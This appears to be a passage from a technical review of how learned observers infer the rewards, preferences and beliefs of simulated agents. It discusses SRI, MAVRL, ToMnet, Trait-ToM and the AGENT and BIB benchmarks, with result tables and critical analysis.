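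For pick-and-place, Schwarzer and colleagues tried demonstrators that only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. SRI scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for reinforcement learning on the true reward. Behavioural cloning and two methods that learn by imitating an expert, GAIL and AIRL, scored zero or slightly less. These three methods had little chance, because each learned from one task alone and treated the gesture as the behaviour to copy, whereas SRI was trained on similar gestures for 1,280 labelled goals. The theorem assumes a continuous reward, so it doesn't strictly cover this task, where the true reward jumps when the object reaches its goal.

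*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) instead models such communication explicitly, with a teacher who chooses actions to signal a reward function to an observer. The observer needs no labelled gestures but relies on this model being right, whereas SRI needs the labels and makes no assumption about why people gesture as they do.

In the reach task, SRI did nearly as well as the true reward when the hand went to a systematically wrong place, even the mirror image of the goal. This is unsurprising because always sending the hand to the opposite point loses no information, and a network with labels can learn to reverse the rule. Random errors are harder to handle because they lose information. SRI still performed well with hands that moved randomly 87% of the time, but clearly worse than with hands that were consistently wrong.

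The most difficult demonstrators circled around a wrong position. The table shows how SRI's score with them depended on the amount of training data.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Reinforcement learning on the true reward scored 0.96 on reaching and 0.90 on pick-and-place. Adding goals seems to help more than adding labels. On reaching, 128,000 labels spread over 1,280 goals did better than 800,000 labels spread over 80 goals. The pick-and-place scores differ in the same direction, but by no more than the measurement uncertainty.

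When the labels missed part of the space, SRI sometimes inferred a reward that the reinforcement learner could exploit. The learner would find an unlabelled region where the network happened to predict a high reward, and settle there. An imitation method can guard against this by keeping the robot close to the demonstrations, but that would be pointless if the demonstrator was circling the wrong spot. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the robot close to labelled states instead, or collecting new labels where it goes.

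In all of these experiments, the training and test demonstrators belonged to the same class. For example, a network trained on mirrored hands was tested on other mirrored hands with new goals. The results therefore show that one SRI architecture can learn to interpret many kinds of behaviour, but they don't show that a trained network can interpret a kind absent from its training. Bayesian inference with a fitted prior would be enough to achieve all of these scores.

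Mixing the classes in training would help only partly. Suppose half the training hands go straight to their goals and half go to the mirror image. However many times a new hand demonstrates one goal, the ideal network still gives equal probability to the place the hand went and its mirror image. A single demonstration with a known goal would show which kind of hand it is. The first algorithm of Shah and colleagues uses known goals in this way, although it needs thousands of them. SRI uses its labels in training and gets only unlabelled behaviour from the new agent.

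*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies reward inference from demonstrators who are still learning their task. A network trained on beginners may infer the wrong rewards from the same people a month later, when their detours are more likely to be deliberate.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

An observer can also get information about a person's goals from what the person approves of. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine demonstrations with three kinds of judgement on a robot's behaviour: choosing the better of two runs, rating a run from one to five, and stopping a run that is going badly. They write down a probability model for each. For stops, the probability that the person intervenes at step τ, having not done so before, is

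$$h_\tau = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t\le\tau}\rho^{\,\tau-t}\,\Delta_t\Big),$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the value lost by the robot's action at step t, λ sets how strict the person is, and ρ sets how slowly the person forgets. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, a mistake that loses 0.5 leads to a stop 39% of the time at that step. If the person lets it pass and the robot makes no further mistakes, the probability is 5% at the next step.

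All four models use the same reward function, so their log probabilities can be added without anyone choosing how to weight demonstrations against ratings. A network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and training makes the feedback more probable while keeping these estimates close to a fixed Gaussian prior. Baur and colleagues call this amortised inference, but it amortises over the states of one environment, not over people. The network never receives a person's behaviour as input, so a new person with a different goal requires a new round of training.

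MAVRL was tested in three small grids and three standard control problems, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a nearly optimal one gets 100. With all four kinds of feedback, it scored between 93.5 and 100 and beat the best single kind in every grid, but it also had more feedback in total. When every method on the grids received a total of 64 items, the full combination averaged 54, while comparisons alone averaged 68 and demonstrations with ratings averaged 81. Different kinds of feedback can complement each other, but adding more kinds doesn't always help when the total is limited.

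Baur and colleagues then tested wrong behaviour models. The simulated demonstrator acted almost at random, with a reliability β of 0.1, while the model assumed a nearly perfect planner with β = 10. With unlimited data, a wrong β would only rescale the reward, but with one demonstration per grid, the model treated each random step as strong evidence. With demonstrations alone, the score fell from 80 to 15 in one grid and from 95 to 10 in another. With all four kinds of feedback, it fell from 100 to 38 and from 100 to 50, so correct feedback of the other three kinds made up for only part of the loss. When one of those three kinds was wrong instead, MAVRL kept at least 90% of its score.

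These errors concern how reliable or how strict the person is. The tests don't include a person whose mistakes all go in one direction, like the mirrored hand. All the feedback was synthetic, and Baur and colleagues leave testing with real people, with their biases and inconsistencies, to future work.

### Where true labels could come from

In a simulation, the program that makes the agents has access to their rewards, so labelling takes almost no effort. Schwarzer and colleagues describe extending SRI to settings where someone has to estimate the rewards as an important open problem. One difficulty is the time labelling would take. They suggest that simple tasks may need few enough labels to collect by hand. On the reach task, where a robot only has to move its hand to a point, 80 goals with 1,000 labelled states each gave a score of 0.79. Labelling those 80,000 states by hand would take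 about 111 hours at five seconds each.

Goals take less effort to label than rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues also describe a variant that predicts the goal's coordinates, which needs one label per task, and they report that it performs well. This approach works when everyone agrees on what form a goal can take. A position in space is easy to write down, but someone tidying a kitchen may care about speed, noise and where the knives go, and may not be able to say how much each matters.

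In some situations the goal is obvious. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Milliken and Hollinger that estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. Goal labels like this one are probably accurate, but they cover only the goals that people share, and an observer of a particular person mostly needs to learn the goals that differ between people.

Labels could also come from ratings, preferences or facial expressions. Each needs its own model of how a person's reward leads to the label, and that model can be wrong in the same ways as a model of planning. If people rate a robot highly because it looks confident, a network trained on those ratings will learn that they want a robot that looks confident.

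Two recent methods use weaker information in place of reward labels. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Someone still has to supply the limits, and if one is too strict, the method may discard the true reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot direct a person's attention to aspects of the task that the first demonstrations left unclear. The robot then treats the new demonstrations as reliable about those aspects and unreliable about the rest. This behaviour model is more detailed, but the designers still wrote it.

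The most direct way to get demonstrations with known goals is to assign people goals and record what they do. Schwarzer and colleagues list several earlier studies that used human demonstrations with known rewards to estimate features of the demonstrators, such as how noisy they were or what they wrongly believed about their surroundings. Such data contain real human errors, which simulated data can't be guaranteed to contain. But the theorem requires people to pursue an assigned goal in the same way as one of their own, and they may not. Someone told to fetch the orange object may walk straight to it because the experimenter is watching, or stroll because the outcome doesn't matter to them. If the data were labelled only with the goal, the network would learn to interpret other people's straight walks and strolls as if people pursued their own goals this way.

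## Networks trained to model populations of artificial agents

An observer that only predicts an agent's behaviour needs no reward labels, because the agent's next actions show whether the predictions were right. Rabinowitz and colleagues used this idea to build ToMnet, a network named after theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Most later observers of this kind derive from ToMnet, which is also one of the few that researchers have compared with exact Bayesian inference from the wrong prior.

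### Three networks and what each receives

ToMnet learns from a long series of encounters, each with one agent. In each encounter it receives recordings of the agent in some past rooms, and sometimes the start of its walk in a new one, and has to predict what the agent will do next. It sees the whole room, even if the agent can see only part of it. It never receives the agent's reward function, its policy or a label that identifies it. Three networks, trained together, divide the work:

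- The character net reads the past episodes one at a time, turns each into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up. The sum, called the character embedding, has two or eight numbers in most of the experiments.
- The mental-state net reads the agent's walk so far in the current room, along with the character embedding. Its output is a second code for whatever matters about the agent at this moment, such as what it has already seen.
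- The prediction net receives both codes and the current state of the room. It gives a probability for each next action, a probability that the agent will end up taking each object, and a forecast of which squares the agent will visit.

If there are no past episodes, the character embedding is zero, and the prediction depends only on what the agents in the training population have in common. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore compare the trained weights to a prior and the character embedding to a posterior.

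ToMnet has no reward function in its inputs, outputs or training loss, so researchers can't extract a reward and give it to a planner, as Yu and colleagues did with their own model after moving the barrier in their maze. If the rooms change, ToMnet itself must predict what the agent will do.

### One species tested on another

The simplest agents are the ones from the earlier example, which have no goals and pick among five moves with fixed probabilities. The generator draws these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, and Rabinowitz and colleagues call the agents with one value of α a species. If an agent has made the same move n times out of n, exact inference gives a probability of

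$$\frac{\alpha+n}{5\alpha+n}$$

that it will make that move again. For the lopsided species with α = 0.01, the probability rises from 96% after one move to 99% after five. For the more even species with α = 3, it rises from 25% to 40%.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species. On new agents of the same species, the networks' predictions were close to these values. They then tested each network on agents of the other species, giving it a single observed move, and its average error was close to what exact inference would produce with the wrong α.

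That error is large. When exact inference uses the prior for α = 0.01 on agents with α = 3, its loss per prediction is 1.90 nats higher than with the right prior. Using the prior for α = 3 on agents with α = 0.01 adds 1.18 nats. More data helps because both priors give some weight to every possible policy. After five observed moves, the extra losses fall to 1.02 and 0.85 nats.

This result is direct evidence for a fitted prior. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in their training population, so the difference in their predictions came from the generator of that population. They also did well on their own species, which rules out the possibility that a network does well on other species only because it always guesses cautiously. Rabinowitz and colleagues write that the result is unsurprising, given what was already known about meta-learning.

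However, the test could not have detected a transferable skill. Every species makes each of the five moves equally often on average, so a single move doesn't reveal an agent's species or whether the agent is unfamiliar. The comparison therefore distinguishes a fitted prior from a shortcut, but not from an ability to adapt that takes effect only with more evidence.

It is also a toy case because the agents ignore the room, so there is no goal to infer and no planning to understand. Everything relevant about an agent is contained in five numbers, the counts of how often it made each move. Exact inference is therefore easy to compute here, but it becomes much harder once agents plan.

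Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on a mixture of the two species, and it learned to predict both. If half the agents come from each species, an observer using exact inference gives a 61% probability that an agent will repeat its first move, the average of 96% and 25%. If the agent does repeat the move, the probability that it belongs to the lopsided species rises to 79%, and if it makes a different move, that probability falls to 5%. The observer thus infers the species and the individual's habits together, and the mixture bound limits its total extra loss to ln 2. But neither species is foreign to this network, because the designers corrected the error by widening the generator, which they could do because they knew which agents were missing.

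### Planners with a favourite object

The next agents use value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, to find the best route through 11×11 rooms with up to four random walls and four objects. Taking any object ends the episode. Each agent's rewards for the four objects come from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so one object usually has nearly all the reward. The agents lose 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for walking into a wall.

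Given one complete walk by an agent, ToMnet could broadly predict what the agent would do in a new room. In a harder version, it was given only one move from each of up to ten past rooms, and its predictions improved with more rooms. Even with no past rooms, it did better than chance because all these agents behave alike in some ways. For example, it predicted that an agent enclosed with only one object would take that object, whatever its preferences, since this ends the episode and stops the penalties for moving.

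When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents, the agents formed groups according to their favourite object. The network had learned the part of the reward function that mattered for prediction, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. This case was easy because each agent had one dominant reward, so inferring its goal was mostly a choice among four objects. The experiment in which a fifth of the agents were reluctant to walk is harder because the observer network has to use the length of the walk as well as its endpoint.

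Rabinowitz and colleagues did not repeat the foreign-species test with planners. They did not, for instance, train on agents with one favourite object and test on agents that value two objects equally. Other researchers later tested a variant called ToMnet-G on unfamiliar animated scenes from the AGENT benchmark.

### Agents that are themselves trained networks

Hand-written planners are predictable in ways that most agents are not, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also used agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. These agents had to reach a marked square (the subgoal) and then take their preferred object. There were three species. Blind agents received only their own last action and reward. Sighted agents without memory saw a 5×5 window around themselves and reacted to what was in it. Sighted agents with memory saw the same window and could remember earlier views.

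The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others. Each group of 120 came from only 30 networks. For each species, the researchers trained 33 networks from different random starting points, kept the best 20, and assigned ten to training and ten to testing. They then made four agents with different preferences from each network by swapping its object inputs, so that a network that sought the blue object would now seek, say, the pink one.

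The table shows the losses on the test agents when Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of ToMnet. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all five actions would give an action loss of 1.61.

| Parts used with the prediction net | Next action | Objects taken |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |

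ToMnet's character net matters most for predicting which object an agent will take, as expected, since past episodes reveal the agent's preferences. When the researchers gave the full network another agent's character embedding, its action loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than guessing. ToMnet therefore relies on what it has inferred about the individual agent.

ToMnet generalised well to new agents from the same generator, with an action loss of 0.73, compared with 0.72 on the agents used in training. The new agents had the same designs, task and training method as the old ones, and differed only in their random starting points. The researchers had also discarded the weakest networks, so ToMnet was never trained or tested on an agent that had learned the task badly.

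An additional penalty that forced the embeddings to carry less information made them easier to interpret, with some dimensions encoding the species and others the preferred object. The embeddings also separated the sighted agents without memory into two groups, one that followed walls by the left-hand rule and one that used the right-hand rule. The observer, trained only to predict, had found a difference that the researchers had not deliberately created and did not know about.

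For blind agents, the part of ToMnet's embedding that encodes preference stayed at its prior value. This uncertainty was correct because a blind agent cannot see the objects, so its preference does not affect where it goes and, as with the nearest-taker, cannot be inferred from its path.

### Predicting an agent that is mistaken

In the Sally–Anne test, a child watches a doll called Sally put a toy in a basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, moves the toy to her box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If children understand that Sally can be wrong, they answer that she will look in the basket.

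Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test for ToMnet. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5×5 window notices a swap only if it happens within two squares. In the main test, the researchers moved the agent past its preferred blue object and on to the subgoal. If the object then moved within the agent's view, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location, but a swap outside its view did not change its next step.

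ToMnet's input included every swap, even those the agent missed, so it had to separate its own information from the agent's. It predicted the correct pattern for agents it had not trained on, except that it wrongly predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agent's next step. When trained on agents with different fields of view, it could infer from past behaviour how far each agent could see.

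Most surprisingly, a ToMnet trained on the same agents in rooms where swaps never happened still predicted much the same pattern in the test. Its training loss did not directly constrain its predictions after a swap, so this is a small example of successful transfer to a changed environment.

It is less clear that the network had learned about false beliefs. Agents with small windows respond to nearby objects and to what they passed earlier, whether or not anything swaps. An observer that had learned only this would predict that a distant swap makes little difference, and would pass the test without representing beliefs. The soft boundary is compatible with both explanations. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the results to the training data and not to the architecture, which they describe as very straightforward.

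Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet to predict what an agent believes about the location of each object. This version needs labels, which came from an additional output that the agents had learned to produce but that did not control their actions. They expect the method not to scale in this form, because people rarely report their beliefs in such detail and there are too many possible beliefs to predict them all.

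### When agents arrive in sequence

ToMnet always trained on agents sampled at random from the whole population. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied an observer that instead meets one type of agent at a time and never sees earlier types again. They also proposed an architecture, Trait-ToM. ToMnet feeds the character embedding into its prediction net as an extra input, whereas Trait-ToM uses the embedding to generate the weights of two of the net's layers, so each agent in effect gets its own prediction network. "Dynamic" in the title refers to these weights, which the system recomputes as it sees more of an agent, and not to the agents' traits, which stay fixed.

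The agents had to pick up a key and take it to a door of their preferred colour. There were 32 kinds of agent, one for each combination of four colours, four fields of view and two ways of searching. Random walkers wandered until they found the object they needed, while guessers went to a place where it might be and guessed again if it was not there. The observer saw three past episodes of each agent. In training it also received the agent's preferred colour and its current intention, which was to find something, go to it or pick it up.

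The table shows how often the two observers predicted the intention correctly, in percent.

| Training order | Random walkers, ToMnet | Random walkers, Trait-ToM | Guessers, ToMnet | Guessers, Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds mixed | 88.1 | 91.0 | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| Guessers first | 53.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| Random walkers first | 36.6 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 54.6 |

Trait-ToM did better in every comparison, by 2 to 11 percentage points. The order of training had a much larger effect: training on the agent types one after another instead of mixed together reduced accuracy by 22 to 52 points. The lowest score was ToMnet's 36.6% on random walkers it had been trained on early, which is hardly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three intentions.

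The effect of training order limits the theoretical result that training leads to exact Bayesian inference. Exact inference about a fixed population would reach the same prior regardless of the order in which the agents appeared. A network trained by gradient descent on a stream of agents gives more weight to recent agents and partly overwrites what it learned from earlier ones, so its fitted prior reflects the end of its training rather than all of it. An assistant that kept learning from one household after another could have this problem, but a designer with a simulator can avoid it by shuffling the agents.

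Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well each observer predicted agents of types it had not yet encountered, averaged over the whole sequence. This is a modest cross-generator test because the unseen types searched differently or saw further. Trait-ToM again did better than ToMnet. Without a score for exact inference from the types already seen, the result cannot show whether Trait-ToM had adapted to the new types or had learned a prior that suited them better.

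The two observers performed almost equally well on false beliefs. The correlation between the predicted and true effect of a swap was 0.929 for ToMnet and 0.936 for Trait-ToM when agents had a 3×3 view, and 0.850 and 0.864, respectively, when they had a 9×9 view.

The last experiment tested whether the predictions could help an assistant guide another agent. The assistant could see the whole maze, while the agent, a guesser, had a 3×3 view and didn't know that its door had moved just after it picked up the key. At each step, the assistant could tell the guesser what to do next, for a penalty, or leave it alone. Assistants trained by reinforcement learning with either observer's predictions helped the guesser succeed more often than it did alone. The assistant that used Trait-ToM achieved the higher success rate with fewer interventions. Better prediction can therefore lead to better help,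 but the assistants learned to help because the researchers wrote a reward for it. The guesser also always obeyed, which made the task easier than helping a person would be.

### Separate outputs for beliefs and desires

ToMnet's embeddings are hard to edit. For example, it is not easy to find which number to change to predict where an agent would go if it thought the library was closed. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, therefore trained an observer that first predicts the agent's preferences and beliefs, then uses those predictions and the agent's path so far to predict where it is going.

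The simulated pedestrians move around a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as food and study. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the places it believes are open. Every place is actually open, so a pedestrian's only possible mistake is to believe that an open place is closed. For each trip, the simulator picks a category, then a destination in that category that the pedestrian believes is open, and finally a route close to the shortest one. The observer sees ten past trips, five recent trips and the beginning of the current one. If a pedestrian used to visit a place but has avoided it recently, the pedestrian probably believes it is closed.

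Doering and colleagues trained the observer on only 2,040 trips by 15 agents under eight patterns of belief. They tested it on new trips by the same agents, on 15 new agents with different preferences, and on both groups under two new patterns of belief. They compared it with an informed Bayesian model, which estimates a prior from past visits and has a built-in assumption that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. The table gives the percentage of trips for which each method picked the right destination when the agent was halfway along its route. Random guessing would score 4%.

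| Method | Known agents | New agents | Known agents, new beliefs | New agents, new beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 12.3 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 14.2 |
| Trained observer | 36.3 | 36.1 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Informed Bayesian model | 34.8 | 40.4 | 34.0 | 39.8 |

Given the complete route, the observer scored 55.6% on known agents and 56.9% on new ones under familiar beliefs, and 51.9% and 55.9% under new beliefs. The new agents seem to have been easier to predict, since both of the other methods did better on them, so the observer's higher scores on new agents don't show that it generalized without loss. Halfway along the route, under familiar beliefs, the informed model scored 5.6 points higher on new agents than on known ones, while the observer scored 0.2 points lower. With 480 trips in each group, this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if part of what the observer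 learned was specific to the 15 training agents.

Scores for the complete route are a poor measure of inference about minds, because the pedestrian has already arrived and an observer could get every trip right by looking at the last point. The informed model scored between 93% and 94% on complete routes. Doering and colleagues explain that their network averages over all the points of the route and gets no signal that the trip has ended, which dilutes the information about the destination. The gap of nearly 40 points therefore comes mostly from how the network processes a route.

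Apart from their preferences, the new agents also share nearly everything with the old ones: the map, the categories, the way of choosing a route and the rule that connects beliefs to destinations. The two new belief patterns mark ten places as closed, and eight of these were also closed in at least one training pattern. The tests cover new rewards and new combinations of beliefs inside one simulator, and a fitted prior would be enough to do well on them.

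The observer's predictions of belief are weak. It correctly classified 76.1% of places as believed open or believed closed, but answering "open" every time would score 86.5%, because only 13.5% of the places in the eight patterns are believed closed. Doering and colleagues rightly prefer the F1 score for closed places, which balances how many of them the observer finds against how many of its "closed" answers are right. The observer's F1 score was 33%, compared with 24% for always answering "closed" and zero for always answering "open".

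Doering and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the rarity of false beliefs in the data. When they trained and tested the observer with more closed places (about 30% on average), its F1 rose to 52%, from 39% with the earlier setting in this series of runs. However, the F1 for always answering "closed" would also rise, from 24% to 46%. The observer's lead over that strategy shrank from 15 points to 6, so its higher score is not good evidence that it got better at inferring beliefs.

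Doering and colleagues then edited the predicted beliefs and desires to test whether the predicted destination changed as it should. Replacing an agent's desires with those typical of another category raised that category's probability by 14 to 34 percentage points. Editing beliefs had much less effect. When they marked the true destination as closed, its predicted probability fell by only 1.5 points for known agents and 2.4 for new ones. Pedestrians in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. A version of the observer without any belief output predicted destinations about equally well. The belief output therefore has some influence on the network's predictions, but far less than beliefs have on the pedestrians' choices.

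It is also uncertain whether the separate outputs improve prediction. In the main comparison with new beliefs, the observer scored 51.9% for known agents at the end of the route, while a network that had the same training labels but could bypass the belief and desire outputs scored 43.6%. In a separate set of runs with five random starting points, the network that could bypass them did better, scoring 25.3% to the observer's 19.6%. Doering and colleagues therefore claim that the model has the advantage of being editable, not that it has better raw accuracy.

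### A proposed definition

These systems predict different things and test themselves in different ways, which makes it hard to say when a machine has a theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes to define the problem as learning a function

$$f:\mathcal A\times\mathcal E\to\mathcal M,\qquad m:\mathcal E\to\mathcal O.$$

Here f takes an agent from the set 𝒜 in an environment from the set ℰ and returns a model m of that agent. The model then takes an environment and returns "insights" from the set 𝒪, such as the agent's intention, next action or emotional state. ToMnet fits this description fairly well. The character net corresponds to f, and the prediction net with a fixed character embedding corresponds to m. In a second version of the definition, f takes a class of agents instead of an individual, so an observer can start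 with a stereotype and refine it while getting to know an individual. A ToMnet trained on two species does something similar when it infers the species and the individual together.

Cuzzolin adds eight principles for a machine theory of mind, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and AI. ToMnet satisfies some of them, since it produces several kinds of output and expresses uncertainty as probabilities, but it fails others. A machine theory of mind should keep learning, but ToMnet's weights are fixed after training. It should also learn from interaction as well as observation, and look for evidence that would settle an ambiguity, but ToMnet only observes passively. Looking for such evidence matters for reward inference because an agent's behavior in one well-chosen room can reveal rewards that many ordinary walks leave ambiguous.

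Cuzzolin also considers training on true mental states artificial, because no realistic setting provides them. Doering and colleagues train on such labels, arguing that without known beliefs and desires, nobody could tell whether a network had inferred a mental state or only something that correlates with it. Both points are right. Simulated labels let researchers check a method, but they do not show that it would work on people, whose mental states are not labeled.

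An observer can meet the definition without having a transferable skill, because the definition specifies what kind of function to learn but not how accurate it must be or for which agents. An observer that relies on a fitted prior therefore qualifies, as does one that adapts. For agents that an observer has never met, Cuzzolin recommends that the observer start by simulating its own thinking, at least if the other agent seems similar enough. This would replace a prior fitted to thousands of artificial agents with one based on a single agent, the observer itself, which would still have to judge the similarity.

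## Tests on agents and scenes from outside the training generator

Apart from ToMnet's cross-species test, whose agents had no goals, nearly all the tests described so far used agents from the observer's training generator or close variants of them. Other researchers have tested observers on scenes, agents and stories that differ more from the training data. Scores usually fall on these tests, and finding out why takes several comparisons.

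### What a cross-generator test has to compare

Researchers train an observer on one generator, A, and test it on new agents from both A and a foreign generator, B. They then train a second observer on B and test it on B's agents. Its score is a ceiling, roughly the best that this kind of observer can get on those agents. Finally, they compute the mismatched Bayesian baseline by running exact inference on B's agents with A's prior.

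The nearest-takers, which ignore their own preferences, show what each score contributes. Suppose they make up 20% of A's agents and 80% of B's, and an observer must infer each agent's preference from one walk. Exact inference then has the following average log loss per agent (lower is better).

| Prior | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's prior (20% nearest-takers) | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| B's prior (80% nearest-takers) | 0.37 | 0.62 |

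An observer with A's prior has three times as much loss on B's agents as on A's. About two thirds of the increase occurs because B's agents are harder to interpret. Most of them would take the nearby object whatever they preferred, so even an observer with the right prior has a loss of 0.62 on them. The wrong prior adds only 0.19.

A network trained on A that scores 0.27 on A and 0.81 on B therefore behaves like a fitted prior. As in ToMnet's cross-species test, a single observation is not enough to tell which population the agent comes from, so a test for a transferable skill needs more evidence, such as several walks by each agent.

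### New scenes with the same kind of agent

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, turned experiments on infants into a benchmark of 8,400 computer-generated 3D animations. In each trial, the observer watches one or more familiarisation videos of an agent (a sphere, cone or cube) and then a test video of the same agent. The test video has an expected version, in which the agent behaves consistently with what came before, and a surprising one. There are four scenarios:

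- **Goal preferences.** The agent goes to one of two objects. At test, the objects may have swapped places, and the surprising agent goes to the other one.
- **Action efficiency.** The agent jumps over or walks round an obstacle. At test, the obstacle is gone or different, and the surprising agent takes a path that no longer makes sense.
- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent takes a curved path partly hidden by a screen. The screen then falls. In the expected version there is an obstacle that explains the detour, and in the surprising version there isn't.
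- **Cost–reward trade-offs.** The agent crosses a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object, but only an easy obstacle to reach another. At test both objects are present, and the surprising agent chooses the one it worked less hard for.

Observers rate how surprising each test video is, without having to name a goal. Accuracy is the percentage of video pairs in which the surprising version gets the higher rating, so guessing would score 50%. Shu and colleagues asked 300 people to rate a quarter of the test trials. The average human ratings ordered every pair correctly, and a single person's ratings ordered about 91% of pairs correctly.

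The benchmark compares two systems. ToMnet-G, a version of ToMnet for 3D scenes, predicts the agent's path, and its surprise is the distance between the predicted and actual paths. BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge, uses inverse planning to infer an agent's goals by finding which goals would make its actions sensible. It rebuilds the scene in a physics engine and tries different values for the objects' rewards and the agent's effort costs. A planner computes the path each combination would produce, and BIPaCK gives more weight to combinations whose paths resemble the observed ones. In the main results, both systems received the true positions of everything in the scene, so neither had to interpret pixels.

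Shu and colleagues trained each system on all four scenarios, on three of them, or on a single scenario with one type of trial left out. In the last two cases, they tested it on the omitted scenario or trial type. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost–reward trade-offs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
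| ToMnet-G, trained on everything | 84 | 98 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| ToMnet-G, new trial type | 75 | 66 | 69 | 48 | 65 |
| ToMnet-G, new scenario | 71 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| BIPaCK, trained on everything | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| BIPaCK, new trial type | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| BIPaCK, new scenario | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

ToMnet-G's average score is close to the human one when it has trained on all the trial types, but it can get some of those trials right without inferring preferences. In two of the four types of goal-preference trial, the less preferred object is behind the harder obstacle at test, so an observer can predict the agent's choice from the obstacles alone. ToMnet-G scored 100% on both. In the other two types, both objects take equal effort to reach and only the preference matters. ToMnet-G scored 57% and 67% on these, while BIPaCK scored 97% and 100%. ToMnet-G had therefore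 hardly learned to infer preferences even in familiar scenes, so its failures in new scenes do not show that such a skill failed to transfer.

ToMnet-G failed most clearly on efficiency trials in which the surprising agent passes straight through a wall. It scored 100% when trained on this type of trial but 5% when not. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network must have followed a consistent wrong rule, probably that agents move in nearly straight lines. A fitted prior would not explain this, because no agent in the training videos passes through walls.

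Leaving out a trial type also meant training on only one scenario, so having fewer examples could explain part of the drop. Even the full training set has only 1,920 trials, which Shu and colleagues say is not enough to train a system from scratch. A network trained more on solid objects might do much better.

### Combining lessons learned separately

A larger training set did not solve the problem in a second benchmark from the same year. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, provide 28,000 training episodes in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and a test trial. The training episodes teach four things separately:

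- An agent walks around barriers to a single object (10,000 episodes).
- An agent chooses consistently between two objects right next to it (10,000).
- A new agent replaces the old one partway through, with one object nearby (4,000).
- An agent shut in by a green barrier uses a key to remove it, then goes to an object (4,000).

The evaluation tasks combine these lessons. In the preference task, for example, an agent repeatedly crosses the grid to one of two distant objects, and the objects have swapped places at test. An observer has to combine what it learned about preferences with what it learned about navigation. In other tasks, an agent takes pointless detours, or a green barrier surrounds the object instead of the agent.

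Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks inspired by ToMnet. Two predict the agent's next action, one encoding the familiarisation trials with a simple feedforward network and the other with a recurrent network. The third predicts the next video frame. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) later compared these networks with HBToM, an inverse planner. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system gave the unexpected version a higher surprise score.

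| What the observer has to expect | Actions, feedforward | Actions, recurrent | Video | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its preferred object to a new place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| A different agent may have different preferences | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| The agent may settle for another object if it can't reach its favourite | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| An efficient agent takes a new short path when the barrier changes | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
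| An agent that has been inefficient may stay inefficient | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| The agent ignores the key if there is no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| The agent fetches the key only if a barrier blocks its object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The networks did best on tests where it was enough to assume that the agent takes the shortest path to an object. With two objects, the recurrent networks predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer one, regardless of which one it had preferred before. The feedforward network scored well below 50% on the preference task because it associated the preference with a place instead of an object.

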